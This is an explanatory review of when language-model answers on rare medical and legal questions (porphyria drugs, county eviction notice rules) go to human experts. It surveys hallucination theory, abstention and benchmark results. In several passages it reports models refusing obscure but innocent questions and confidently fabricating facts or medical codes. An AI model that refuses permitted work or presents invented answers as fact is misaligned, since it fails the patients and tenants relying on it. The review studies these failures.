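# When a language model should call a human: oversight triggers for rarely documented questions in medicine and law

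## What an oversight trigger is and what it must achieve

An oversight trigger is a rule for when a language model's answer must go to a human before anyone acts on it. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Patients and doctors ask them about drugs, tenants and lawyers ask them about deadlines, and they answer nearly everything in the same fluent prose. Triggers are meant to address the concern that these answers are least reliable in the model's sparse region, the set of questions for which its training text held few relevant examples. This region includes many questions about rare diseases and local ordinances. A trigger uses a score on the question or the answer to determine whether to release the answer or pass the matter to a clinician or lawyer. Passing it on is called escalation, or deferral in computer science.

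### How a model learns, and why its answers sound alike

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a computer adjusts the parameters slightly to make the words that actually followed more probable. Pretraining stores facts as parameter values that make certain words more probable in certain contexts, not as entries with a source and a date.

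Repetition strengthens the leaning. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), researchers inserted new facts into the training text of OLMo-7B, an open model, and tracked the probability it gave to the right words. That probability rose each time the model encountered a fact and fell afterwards, so the model learned the fact only as these gains accumulated. When thousands of pages repeat a fact, the model encounters it again before the last gain has faded. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) likewise reports that, at six points during pretraining, the model was more likely to recall facts that occurred more often in the text, and that this link grew stronger as training went on.

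A model thoroughly learns how to word a sentence giving a usual dose in milligrams, because such sentences occur in countless documents about thousands of drugs. For an obscure drug, it uses the same wording with a number that has almost no support, and the result reads just like a sentence about aspirin. Training can even favour this outcome, because a generic continuation often incurs a lower penalty than the rare true one (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*).

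In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Models can't work out birthdays from a pattern, and the paper derives a minimum error rate for facts of this kind. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong. Further training could in principle teach a model to output "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this, because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help.

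*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests how language models respond to terms that do not exist. It recombines pieces of real terms into more than 60,000 invented ones, such as the medical-sounding "levamisole dermatitis" and the legal-sounding "contempt bonis", none of which occurs in a corpus of over two trillion word-pieces. On a sample of invented terms, Google's Gemma 3 12B wrongly accepted 33% when asked whether the term existed, but supplied information for 87% when asked what the term meant. Other models did far better (Qwen 3 8B supplied a meaning for 9%), though the most cautious ones also tended to withhold answers about real, common terms. A model's rate of withholding answers on invented terms correlated much more strongly with its rate on rare real terms (0.76) than with its rate on common ones (0.32).

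The newest models in that test date from 2025. Chat products now often search the web before answering, which Jung and Gonen found helps them decline to answer when a term is invented. Rare real terms are harder to handle, because the search may return a few matches and the model can still garble them. Privacy concerns also prevent some hospitals and other sensitive settings from allowing web searches.

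### Two pairs of questions

A doctor might ask a language model for the usual starting dose of metformin, the standard first drug for type 2 diabetes. Textbooks, leaflets and patient forums all repeat the answer. The same doctor might then ask which anticonvulsant is safe for a patient with acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disorder of haem production. Certain drugs can provoke severe attacks of the disease, including several of the best-known anticonvulsants.

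Published guidance on this question is thin and contradictory. The University of Cape Town's *Safety of Anticonvulsants* lists clonazepam, gabapentin and lamotrigine as apparently the safest, but notes that data on lamotrigine are lacking. *Status epilepticus*, a review of prolonged seizures, lists lamotrigine as contraindicated. *Management of provoked seizure* suggests gabapentin, oxcarbazepine or levetiracetam, based on class IV evidence, the weakest grade. It also lists benzodiazepines, which include clonazepam, among the drugs that can precipitate an attack. For eslicarbazepine, a newer drug, the answer was unknown until Ma and Bonkovsky (2022) reported a laboratory assay that indicated a risk, in *Eslicarbazepine acetate is porphyrogenic and should be used with caution*. A model trained only on earlier text could not have learned of this result.

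The two legal questions differ in the same way. The first is what the US Supreme Court held in *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 case that required police to warn suspects in custody of their rights before interrogation. Law reviews, newspapers and television scripts have restated the holding ever since. The second is how many days' written notice a landlord in a particular county must give before filing to evict a tenant. That answer may appear only in one section of a county code, which the county can amend at any time, and a model can easily give a familiar figure from another jurisdiction instead. Badhe and colleagues describe this contrast in the research on legal errors, where models that do well on bar exam questions often fabricate answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts.

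### From question to release or escalation

Suppose the porphyria question arrives at a hospital's chatbot. The model drafts an answer, say "lamotrigine", which the doctor does not yet see. A second step computes a score, which could be based on the model's stated confidence, the agreement among several drafts, or the number of documents in a searchable library that cover porphyria and seizures together. To use invented numbers, suppose the question scores 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the hospital's threshold is 0.80. The trigger fires, and the question goes to a clinician, with or without the draft. The metformin question scores 0.97, so its answer appears on the screen at once. If the score depends only on the question, the trigger could fire before the model writes a draft.

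DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, model the decision in the same way: the system estimates its probability of being right and escalates if the estimate falls below a threshold, which depends on the cost of a human's time relative to the cost of an error. Their tests on hotel bookings, loan applications, online comments and film preferences show why someone has to set that threshold deliberately. The prompt stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and each model chose whether to act on it or escalate. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini acted and escalated equally often when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. A hospital that simply told its model to ask for help when unsure would therefore be using a threshold that nobody had chosen, and switching models could change it substantially.

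### The four outcomes

A draft answer is either good (right and safe to release) or bad, and the trigger either fires or does not. The table gives counts per 1,000 questions, calculated from rates that Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured in *I-CALM* for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They asked the model to state its confidence and told it that right answers would earn a reward, wrong ones a penalty and "I don't know" a smaller reward. Whenever the model withheld an answer, they made it give its best guess anyway to check whether withholding had been warranted. No human took over in this experiment, but a withheld answer is an adequate substitute for an escalated one.

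| | Draft answer is bad | Draft answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger escalates | needed escalation: 350 | false alarm: 86 |
| Trigger releases | miss: 200 | correct release: 364 |

Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the trigger escalates, here 350 of 550, or 64%. Specificity is the share of good answers that it does not escalate, here 364 of 450, or 81%. Positive predictive value is the share of escalated answers that are bad, here 350 of 436, or 80%. The answer rate is the share of questions answered without human review, here 56%.

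None of these figures is very informative on its own. When Zong and colleagues merely told a small Llama model that it could reply "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of the questions, which gave it perfect sensitivity but a specificity below 1%. Positive predictive value depends heavily on the share of drafts that are bad, which was more than half on PopQA. If the same sensitivity and specificity held in a service where only 5% of drafts are bad, 1,000 questions would yield about 32 needed escalations and 182 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would drop to 15%.

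### Refusals, disclaimers and other safeguards

A refusal only withholds an answer, whereas escalation passes the question to someone who will answer it. The tenant who reads "I can't help with legal questions" still has to find out about the notice. The research literature mostly studies withholding, which it calls abstention. Models do not abstain reliably on their own. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that even highly accurate models often fail to abstain on medical multiple-choice questions when they are uncertain. Giving models an explicit option to abstain helped, but using a larger model or more elaborate prompting helped little.

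A disclaimer leaves the answer in place and adds a caution. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, counts a cautious answer with a disclaimer as a form of abstention, but in the table above it is a release. If "please consult a doctor" follows both the metformin answer and the porphyria answer, it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) illustrates this with a system that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer. The system is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches how often it is right, but the figure is useless for deciding which answers to check.

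If a human reviews every answer, no answer that needs review is missed at the escalation stage, but specificity is zero because every answer that doesn't need review is escalated too. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju note that a system that always escalates saves no human work. Reviewing everything may still be the right policy where questions are few and errors are serious.

Many health services also use a fixed list of emergency symptoms. If a user mentions chest pain or sudden weakness on one side of the body, the service tells them to call an ambulance. The list responds to urgency, regardless of the model's competence. Medical writing covers heart attacks extensively, so the model's answer about chest pain may be excellent, but the list should still trigger. The porphyria question would not trigger it, because it is phrased as a calm question about drug choice.

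Danger is also a separate reason to withhold an answer. A chatbot should decline to explain how to synthesize a nerve agent, even if its training text covered the chemistry well. The eviction question is harmless, and the only reason to withhold an answer is that it may be wrong. Wen and colleagues score these two reasons separately, as conformity with human values and as the model's confidence. They add a third score for whether the question can be answered at all. An eviction question that names no county can't be, so the model should ask which county it concerns. Zong and colleagues also distinguish abstention for lack of knowledge from safety refusal.

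Yona and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to confess deliberate violations of safety rules, but the habit did not carry over to factual errors. They attribute this to a model's inability to report an error that nothing in its internal state marks as one. However, Badhe and colleagues describe heavily tuned models that do carry safety refusals over to obscure but innocent queries. A hospital that counted such a refusal as a successful escalation would overrate its trigger.

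### The argument in four premises

The case for placing triggers on rarely documented questions rests on four claims.

1. Models err more on rare questions than on common ones.
2. A system can detect, from the question or the draft answer, that it faces such a question.
3. Some threshold exists at which the errors caught are worth the false alarms.
4. The human who receives the flagged questions does better on them than the model would have done.

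Premise 1 ties the trigger to rarity. If it were false, a trigger that detected signs of uncertainty might still be useful, but one that measured data coverage, i.e. how much relevant text exists on a question, would not. Premise 1 is also the one that progress in AI could most plausibly weaken. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95–98% of tested facts when given the passage that led up to them, but could not reliably answer questions about 25–33% of the facts without extra reasoning steps. These failures were disproportionately on facts that appear rarely. Extra reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not directly recall. However, all the facts came from Wikipedia, which may never have included a county's notice rule.

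The evidence for detection is weaker. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results for AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random good answer above a random bad one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On realistic factual questions, the values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the good answers. Even at 0.85, about 28% were lost. Limits on premise 2 therefore also limit premise 3, because every good answer withheld sends a professional a false alarm. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a missed error would do, which can be a great deal when a patient with porphyria is given the wrong anticonvulsant.

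Premise 4 is easy to take for granted. Zong and colleagues open with an injured person who asks friends about the deadline for filing a claim. A friend who has just filed a case in the same court may answer correctly, while a corporate lawyer who handles billion-dollar mergers may not, and may not even be licensed to practise in that jurisdiction. Similarly, a general physician who receives the porphyria question at night will find the same conflicting pages that the model learned from, whereas the Cape Town centre can draw on its experience of treating patients with clonazepam and gabapentin.

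## What makes a question rare, and why errors should follow

Whether models err more on rare questions depends on what "rare" means. Researchers use the word for topics with little training text, events that seldom happen, unusual combinations of familiar things, and facts that have recently changed. Anyone who runs a trigger also has to worry about questions unlike those used to set its threshold. A question can be rare in one of these senses but not in the others.

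### Five kinds of rarity

A question falls in the sparse region when little training text covers it. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering obscure questions with the help of a search system, classes a question as long-tail if its subject occurs no more often than some cut-off. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how often the fact being asked about appears. Los Angeles County appears in an enormous number of documents, while a given section of its code may appear in only a handful.

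Doctors call a disease rare when few people have it. The legal counterpart would be a dispute that few people ever have, such as an eviction from a houseboat. This kind of rarity differs from being rarely documented, because the number of people affected does not determine how much is written about a disease or dispute.

A question can also be rare because it combines common elements in an uncommon way. Many documents discuss pregnancy, kidney transplants, or malaria, but few discuss which malaria drug suits a pregnant woman with a transplanted kidney. Counting each term separately would overstate how much relevant text the model was trained on. Badhe and colleagues describe the same problem in language, where models often stumble on sentences that switch between two languages, even when they can handle the components separately.

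Time creates rarity too. Badhe and colleagues distinguish a "new tail" of facts that emerged after training from a "forgotten past" with little presence on today's web. Superseded facts are riskier than either. If a county lengthens its notice period from 14 days to 30, there is still a lot of text on the question, but nearly all of it is wrong because years of leaflets and forum posts give the old period.

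Finally, a question can be rare relative to the cases used to set the threshold. Suppose a hospital sets its threshold on questions that its doctors typed in English, then opens the chatbot to patients, some of whom write Hindi in Latin letters. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that models do consistently worse on such romanized messages than on messages in the same languages' native scripts, even when the models appear to have understood the request. The patients' medical questions may be common, but answers that score 0.80 may no longer have the error rate that the hospital measured.

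How common a problem is can differ greatly from how well it is documented. Cystic fibrosis is a rare disease by the usual definitions, but researchers have studied it for decades and charities publish guides for patients, so a model's training data probably covers its cause and standard treatments thousands of times. A trigger that fired on every disease in a rare-disease register would escalate many good answers about it. Landlords file eviction cases in large numbers, but the lower courts that hear them seldom publish reasoned decisions, and the rule that governs an eviction notice may be in one section of a county code. A tenants' advice service could receive a question about that notice every day, even though the model's training data barely covers it.

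### Where the line falls between rare and common

Even when rarity is measured by counting mentions in text, the cut-off depends on the collection. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, studied a corpus of 167,034 published patient case reports and the much larger body of text that language models had generated from them. They trained a small medical language model further on this corpus, then tested how well it found disease names in scientific abstracts. To see whether the model did worse on rare diseases, they counted how often each disease in two standard tests occurred in the corpus. They classed a disease as rare if it was in the bottom quarter by frequency, among diseases that occurred at all.

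Under that rule, a disease was rare at 3 mentions or fewer on the NCBI-Disease test and at 30 or fewer on BC5CDR-Disease, so a disease with ten mentions would be common on the first test and rare on the second. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of disease names the model found with the share of its finds that were right. They are for the model trained on the full corpus, including repeats.

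| Test | "Rare" means | Rare | Common | Never in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | 3 mentions or fewer | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| BC5CDR-Disease | 30 mentions or fewer | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

On the first test, the model did almost as well on diseases with one to three mentions as on common ones, and noticeably worse only on diseases that never appeared. On the second, it did slightly worse on diseases with up to 30 mentions than on those that never appeared. Part of this is probably noise from the method, because Lazem and Teahan matched names by spelling, so a disease that appeared only under a synonym counted as absent, and the model had already learned from other medical text that Lazem and Teahan did not count. Spotting a disease name is also much easier than answering a question about the disease. Still, a cut-off from one of these tests can't be expected to mean the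 same thing on the other.

### More documents, more right answers

The oldest of the three main explanations for errors on rare questions is that a model's accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents in its training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) tested this by using software to identify the people, places and things in pretraining documents, then counting the documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about which river flows through Vienna, these would be documents that mention both Vienna and the Danube. Accuracy rose with this count across several sets of questions, several training corpora and models of up to 176 billion parameters, and the paper reports both correlational and causal evidence. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimates that models of the time would have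 to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on questions with little supporting text. Letting a model look up documents reduced its dependence on what it had seen in training.

Mallen and colleagues (2023), who built the PopQA questions, measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views instead of a document count. They also found lower accuracy on less popular subjects.

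Badhe and colleagues collect several mechanisms that could produce this pattern, besides the fading of rarely repeated facts during pretraining. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap, and the interference affects rare ones most. Before a model reads any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, and it tends to break unfamiliar names into many fragments that are harder to learn as a unit. When the model generates an answer, common settings discard the least probable next words, which can include the right one.

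That final mechanism can cause an error even when the model has stored the fact, and newer evidence suggests that storage is no longer the main problem, at least for facts on Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models had stored nearly all the facts tested but could not always recall them, which they compare to having a name on the tip of the tongue. Extra reasoning helped most on long-tail facts and on reverse questions, which run a fact backwards, for instance by giving a book and asking for its author. Rare facts are still harder for these models, but the difficulty appears mostly at recall. The 2022 estimate of how far models would have to grow is therefore of little use for judging a current model that reasons before it answers. Reasoning still cannot recall a county code that was never in the training text.

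### The argument from facts seen once

The document counts show a pattern but do not prove that it has to exist. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this for one class of facts. The paper calls them arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, which no one could work out from the rest of the training text.

A tiny training text might contain ten statements about birthdays: four about Ana's, three about Ben's, and one each about Cy's, Dee's and Eve's. Three of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate uses this share, 30%, as the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. A model that has learned the pattern of the source well should therefore produce statements about new people roughly 30% of the time. It has no evidence about these people's birthdays,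 and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their theorem on arbitrary facts assumes that the training text contains no errors, that there is one way to write each answer, and that the questions put to the model follow the same distribution as those in training. Each question also has one right answer, which chance picks from the available options independently of every other question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, a model fresh from pretraining satisfies

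error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that are the only example to answer their question. E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, meaning the difference between how often the model's own output and the training text contain statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training penalty just by rescaling its probabilities.

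For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound works out as follows.

| Training examples (N) | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | none (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The theorem also describes a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% at 100 million examples, so the floor is close to the best a calibrated model can achieve.

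The number of facts seen once gives an estimate of how many facts the training text missed altogether, and the guaranteed errors are on those missing facts. The model may well have memorised a fact it saw once, such as Cy's birthday, and so could answer it correctly.

The bound fits some legal and medical questions badly. Suppose counties choose among only five notice periods, such as 3, 5, 7, 14 and 30 days. E is then 4, so the formula subtracts 2/4, or 50 percentage points, and with s at 20% the bound guarantees nothing. A model that guessed among the five periods would still be wrong most of the time, but this theorem doesn't prove it. Medical facts, moreover, are often not arbitrary. Whether a drug provokes porphyria depends on how it affects haem production in the liver, so a pharmacologist can sometimes predict the answer for a drug nobody has written about, and a model might too.

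Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that tend to appear more than once. Their main example is references to published articles, which recur in indexes, web pages and other articles. The same reasoning would apply to well-known court decisions, so the argument from facts seen once does not explain the fabricated citations that have embarrassed lawyers. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause of invented references.

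Kalai and Vempala's original result left open the possibility that a large enough training corpus would eliminate errors, because its guarantee weakened as the corpus grew unless they added a further assumption. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training text. They show that a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate however much text it has read. Only a model that never innovates is certain to avoid hallucination in their framework. But the framework treats as a fact only what the source of the training text could contain, and it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. These simplifications are reasonable for facts such as birthdays but poor for pharmacology. For example, if a model trained on Wikipedia correctly worked out something that Wikipedia never states,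 the framework would count this as a hallucination.

These results all concern models that have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. The bound applies to a system that must produce an answer itself, so a trigger can also avoid it by calling a human instead.

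### When a familiar answer beats the right one

Models also make mistakes about facts they can state correctly when asked directly, and neither a shortage of documents nor the seen-once argument explains these errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as answers. The "not" rules out Einstein, but a model may still name him because so much text links him to special relativity.

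One study used 2,925 questions, each with a short biography that fits two similar scientists and one fact that rules out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web search. In many of the failures, the same model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

Under the assumptions in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the odds of the right answer against the wrong one are proportional to the product of two ratios: how common the right association is in pretraining relative to the wrong one, and how strongly the question's wording goes with the right association relative to the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers and treating "proportional" as "equal", that the wrong association is 50 times as common but the wording fits the right one ten times as well.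 The odds are then 1/50 × 10, or 1 to 5, and the model is right about 17% of the time. Doubling the text on the right answer raises this only to 29%. If the wrong association were only twice as common, the model would be right 83% of the time without any extra text on the right answer.

A model may therefore be less likely to err on an obscure fact with no popular rival than on a moderately common fact with a very popular one. The best-known anticonvulsants are such rivals in the porphyria question, as are the notice periods of larger jurisdictions in the tenant's question. *RPDR* likewise warns that models tend to confuse long-tail facts with more popular ones.

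To test the role of frequency, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three open models on text about them. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in a fifth. In five steps, the researchers increased how often the text presented one of the shared facts for one person relative to the other. At every step, all three models leaned further towards the person for whom the fact appeared more often. The size of the effect varied a lot between models. On the paper's scale, the preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3 but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2.

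This is good evidence that uneven exposure can bias an answer, but it is much less clear how many everyday errors it explains. Strong associations were just as typical of right answers as of wrong ones. When the researchers blanked out a key phrase in the question, the model's preference shifted by an average of 0.50 where it had answered correctly and 0.45 where it had not. The two papers also share three authors and a set of scientist questions, so they do not confirm each other independently. Those questions offer two candidates and contain a deliberate trap, whereas a doctor usually asks an open question. The theorem in the first paper also assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates. Hu and colleagues accept that this assumption can fail when the two ideas often appear together in the training data, because the model may then use the context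 and avoid the error.

### A test on hospital codes

A result from medical coding fits this account least well. SNOMED CT is a standard vocabulary that assigns a numeric code to each clinical concept so that computers can exchange records. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hospital discharge summaries with the medical terms marked, and asked for each term's code. Depending on the model, 14% to 19% of the codes it returned did not exist in the current US edition.

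Rarer concepts had a slightly higher share of invented codes, but a concept's frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation (correlation −0.039). How often the exact wording occurred made no detectable difference, so a misspelling or one-off abbreviation was no riskier than a standard term. The terms that produced the most invented codes were mainly abbreviations for routine blood measurements that doctors and laboratories write constantly, such as WBC (white blood cells) and MCV (the average volume of a red cell).

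If rarity in hospital practice drove these errors, blood counts should have had some of the fewest. The study is therefore strong evidence against using a hospital's own case frequencies to predict invented codes, but much weaker evidence about the effect of rarity in training text. Born and colleagues counted concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries, where a doctor writes "MCV" and a value without the SNOMED number. To learn the number, a model needs text that gives it next to the name.

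Do (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, asked GPT-4 for the codes of genes, proteins and clinical signs. How often a code appeared in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers, strongly predicted whether GPT-4 got it right. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) likewise found higher counts for the codes that its model mapped correctly. The count of the medical term predicted accuracy less consistently than the count of the code, which agrees with Born and colleagues' finding on wording. Standard gene symbols appeared in these papers about 200 times as often as the codes of the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and symptoms, and Do suggests that gene symbols have in effect become ordinary words.

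Born and colleagues also found slightly more invented codes for more specific concepts than for general ones (a correlation of 0.09). They attribute this to general codes appearing more often in training text, but they did not measure that text.

GPT-5.2 may have made errors on the blood counts because a more familiar answer displaced the correct one. It was told to use SNOMED CT but often gave codes from other vocabularies, such as LOINC, a standard for laboratory tests. For MCV, it sometimes gave 787-2, which is a valid LOINC code for that measurement. The competing-association account would predict this mistake if the training text pairs MCV with its LOINC code more often than with its SNOMED code, but Born and colleagues did not test that explanation.

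The models also gave codes that exist but were wrong for the term. These made up 41% to 56% of all codes, after subtracting the invented and correct ones. The study doesn't report whether these errors correlate with frequency. A model could invent codes equally often for common and rare concepts but still make more mistakes on rare diseases, such as confusing them with similar but more common ones, and this study would not have shown it.

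Employees of Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, wrote the study. That system supplied most of the labels on the test notes, a choice they acknowledge favours their own product, and the frequency counts also came from a commercial engine. The rate of invented codes does not depend on the labels, because anyone can check whether a code exists, but mistakes in labelling or counting would obscure the correlation. Emtelligent has an obvious interest in finding high error rates for general models but no obvious interest in finding a weak link between errors and rarity. The study also used Pearson's correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the data. Across all 272 labelled notes, training and test, the median concept occurred twice and the most frequent 786 times. With counts that uneven, a straight line can miss a risk that falls steeply over the first few mentions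 and then levels off.

Even if these objections are right, a coding trigger that fired only on conditions the hospital seldom sees would miss the invented codes for WBC and MCV, two blood measurements that appear on almost every patient's chart.

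## How well models answer rare medical and legal questions

The coding test asked models for identifiers, but doctors and tenants usually want a diagnosis or a rule. Models do make more errors on these questions when the disease or the law is rare, but rare cases also tend to be difficult in other ways. A patient with a rare disease may have symptoms in several organs and an incomplete record, and a question about local law may require finding the right statute among dozens. A clean test of the first premise would hold these difficulties constant and vary only how much text exists on the subject, and few studies come close to doing this.

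The medical figures are also hard to compare with each other. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, considered the evidence fragmented, so they carried out a systematic review and meta-analysis, searching the literature up to February 2026. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, found 36 studies of diagnosis by language models, with between 6 and 9,681 cases and a median of 78. In 34 of them, people had to judge whether the model's answer matched the right diagnosis. These judgments can vary between people. On 80 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two scorers agreed on only 66% of their scores.

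### Rare diseases in real hospital notes

Many tests of rare-disease diagnosis use tidy published case reports. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws its cases from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of real hospital records. Software searched the notes of 1,000 patients for diseases listed in Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases, and found mentions for 223 patients. Four medical students checked the mentions, and the test kept the 145 patients for whom at least three students agreed. The software also extracted about 128 symptoms and other findings per patient. Each model received this list and had to rank the ten most likely rare diseases.

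Llama 3.3 70B did best of the five open models. It ranked the correct disease first for 20% of the 192 diagnoses and included it in its list of ten for 40%. Mixtral scored 7% and 23%. OpenBioLLM, a Llama 3 model with further training on biomedical text, scored 9% and 26%, so the extra training did not help by itself.

The prompt told the models that the answer was a rare disease, so a preference for common diseases can't explain these errors. But the test included no common diseases, so the results can't show how much better the same models would have done at recognising pneumonia, for example, from an equally long list of findings. The length of the list also makes the task harder. Earlier benchmarks gave models perhaps a tenth as many findings, and a single finding can fit anything from one rare disease to more than a thousand. A hospital note can also mention a rare disease that the patient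 has had for years, while most of the findings relate to the reason for the current visit. The models did better on patients whose findings closely matched those documented for their disease.

### A common disease beside a rare one

In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) tested four Chinese models on 28 published cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that inflames cartilage. They first reworded the cases in language that patients use. Each model read the patient's history and proposed three diagnoses in order of likelihood, then received the examination and test results and gave a final diagnosis. The table shows how often the first choice and the final diagnosis were right.

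| Model | COPD, first choice | COPD, final | Polychondritis, first choice | Polychondritis, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% |

Given only the history, every model did far worse on the rare disease. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since a cough and breathlessness usually do mean something common, and a good doctor might also leave polychondritis off a first list of three. The final diagnoses are a fairer comparison, and the models differed more there. Doubao got 25 of the 28 COPD cases and 22 of the 28 polychondritis cases right, while Kimi still missed 21 of the 28 polychondritis cases.

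Wang and colleagues also classified the mistakes behind the wrong final diagnoses. In the polychondritis cases, the most common mistake was ignoring negative evidence, such as a test result that should have ruled out a diagnosis (21 of 61 mistakes). Only 9 fit the pattern that the competing-association account predicts, in which the model notices signs of the rare disease but still chooses a more common one. That may be an undercount, because mistakes where the model missed the telling sign entirely would be classified differently.

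The study can't separate the effect of rarity from that of complexity. Wang and colleagues chose polychondritis because a doctor has to combine signs from several organs to diagnose it, whereas COPD mainly affects the lungs and has clear criteria. Including a common disease with symptoms across several organs, such as an underactive thyroid, would have helped to distinguish the two effects. Because the study tested only one rare and one common disease and ran each case once, its result is suggestive at best about rare diseases in general.

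### How much of the failure is missing evidence

A model can fail to diagnose a rare disease because it lacks information about the disease or about the patient. The large benchmark by Reese and colleagues helps distinguish these causes because it tested language models and a conventional program, Exomiser, on the same evidence. Exomiser, which diagnostic laboratories use widely, compares a patient's findings with stored profiles of known diseases. The benchmark used 5,213 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases, with an average of 16 standardised findings per case. Neither the language models nor Exomiser received any genetic data.

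| Right diagnosis | Exomiser | Best language model (o1-preview) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| In the top three | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| In the top ten | 58.5% | 36.8% |

Since both had the same findings, missing evidence can't explain the difference between them. The language model either lacked knowledge that Exomiser's database holds or failed to use it. But Exomiser's result suggests that the findings often weren't enough to identify the disease, because the right one was missing from its top ten in about four cases out of ten. The comparison has weaknesses. Some of the researchers belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser, and Exomiser was designed to take a list of standardised terms as input. The language models also date mostly from 2024.

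Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, tested their model, RareSeek-R1, on the same 4,306 hospital cases with two kinds of evidence. The model ranked the correct disease first in 68% of cases when it read the full notes, but in only 19% when it received just the list of findings that software had extracted from those notes. The diseases were equally rare in both tests, so the drop of 49 percentage points came entirely from the change in evidence. Exomiser, which also used findings extracted this way, got 6% of these cases right.

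However, full notes may make a model seem better at diagnosis than it is. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to genetic findings, imaging and the patient's response to treatment, which the extraction software often missed. If a note records a genetic result or a good response to a drug that treats only a few diseases, someone has already done much of the diagnostic work.

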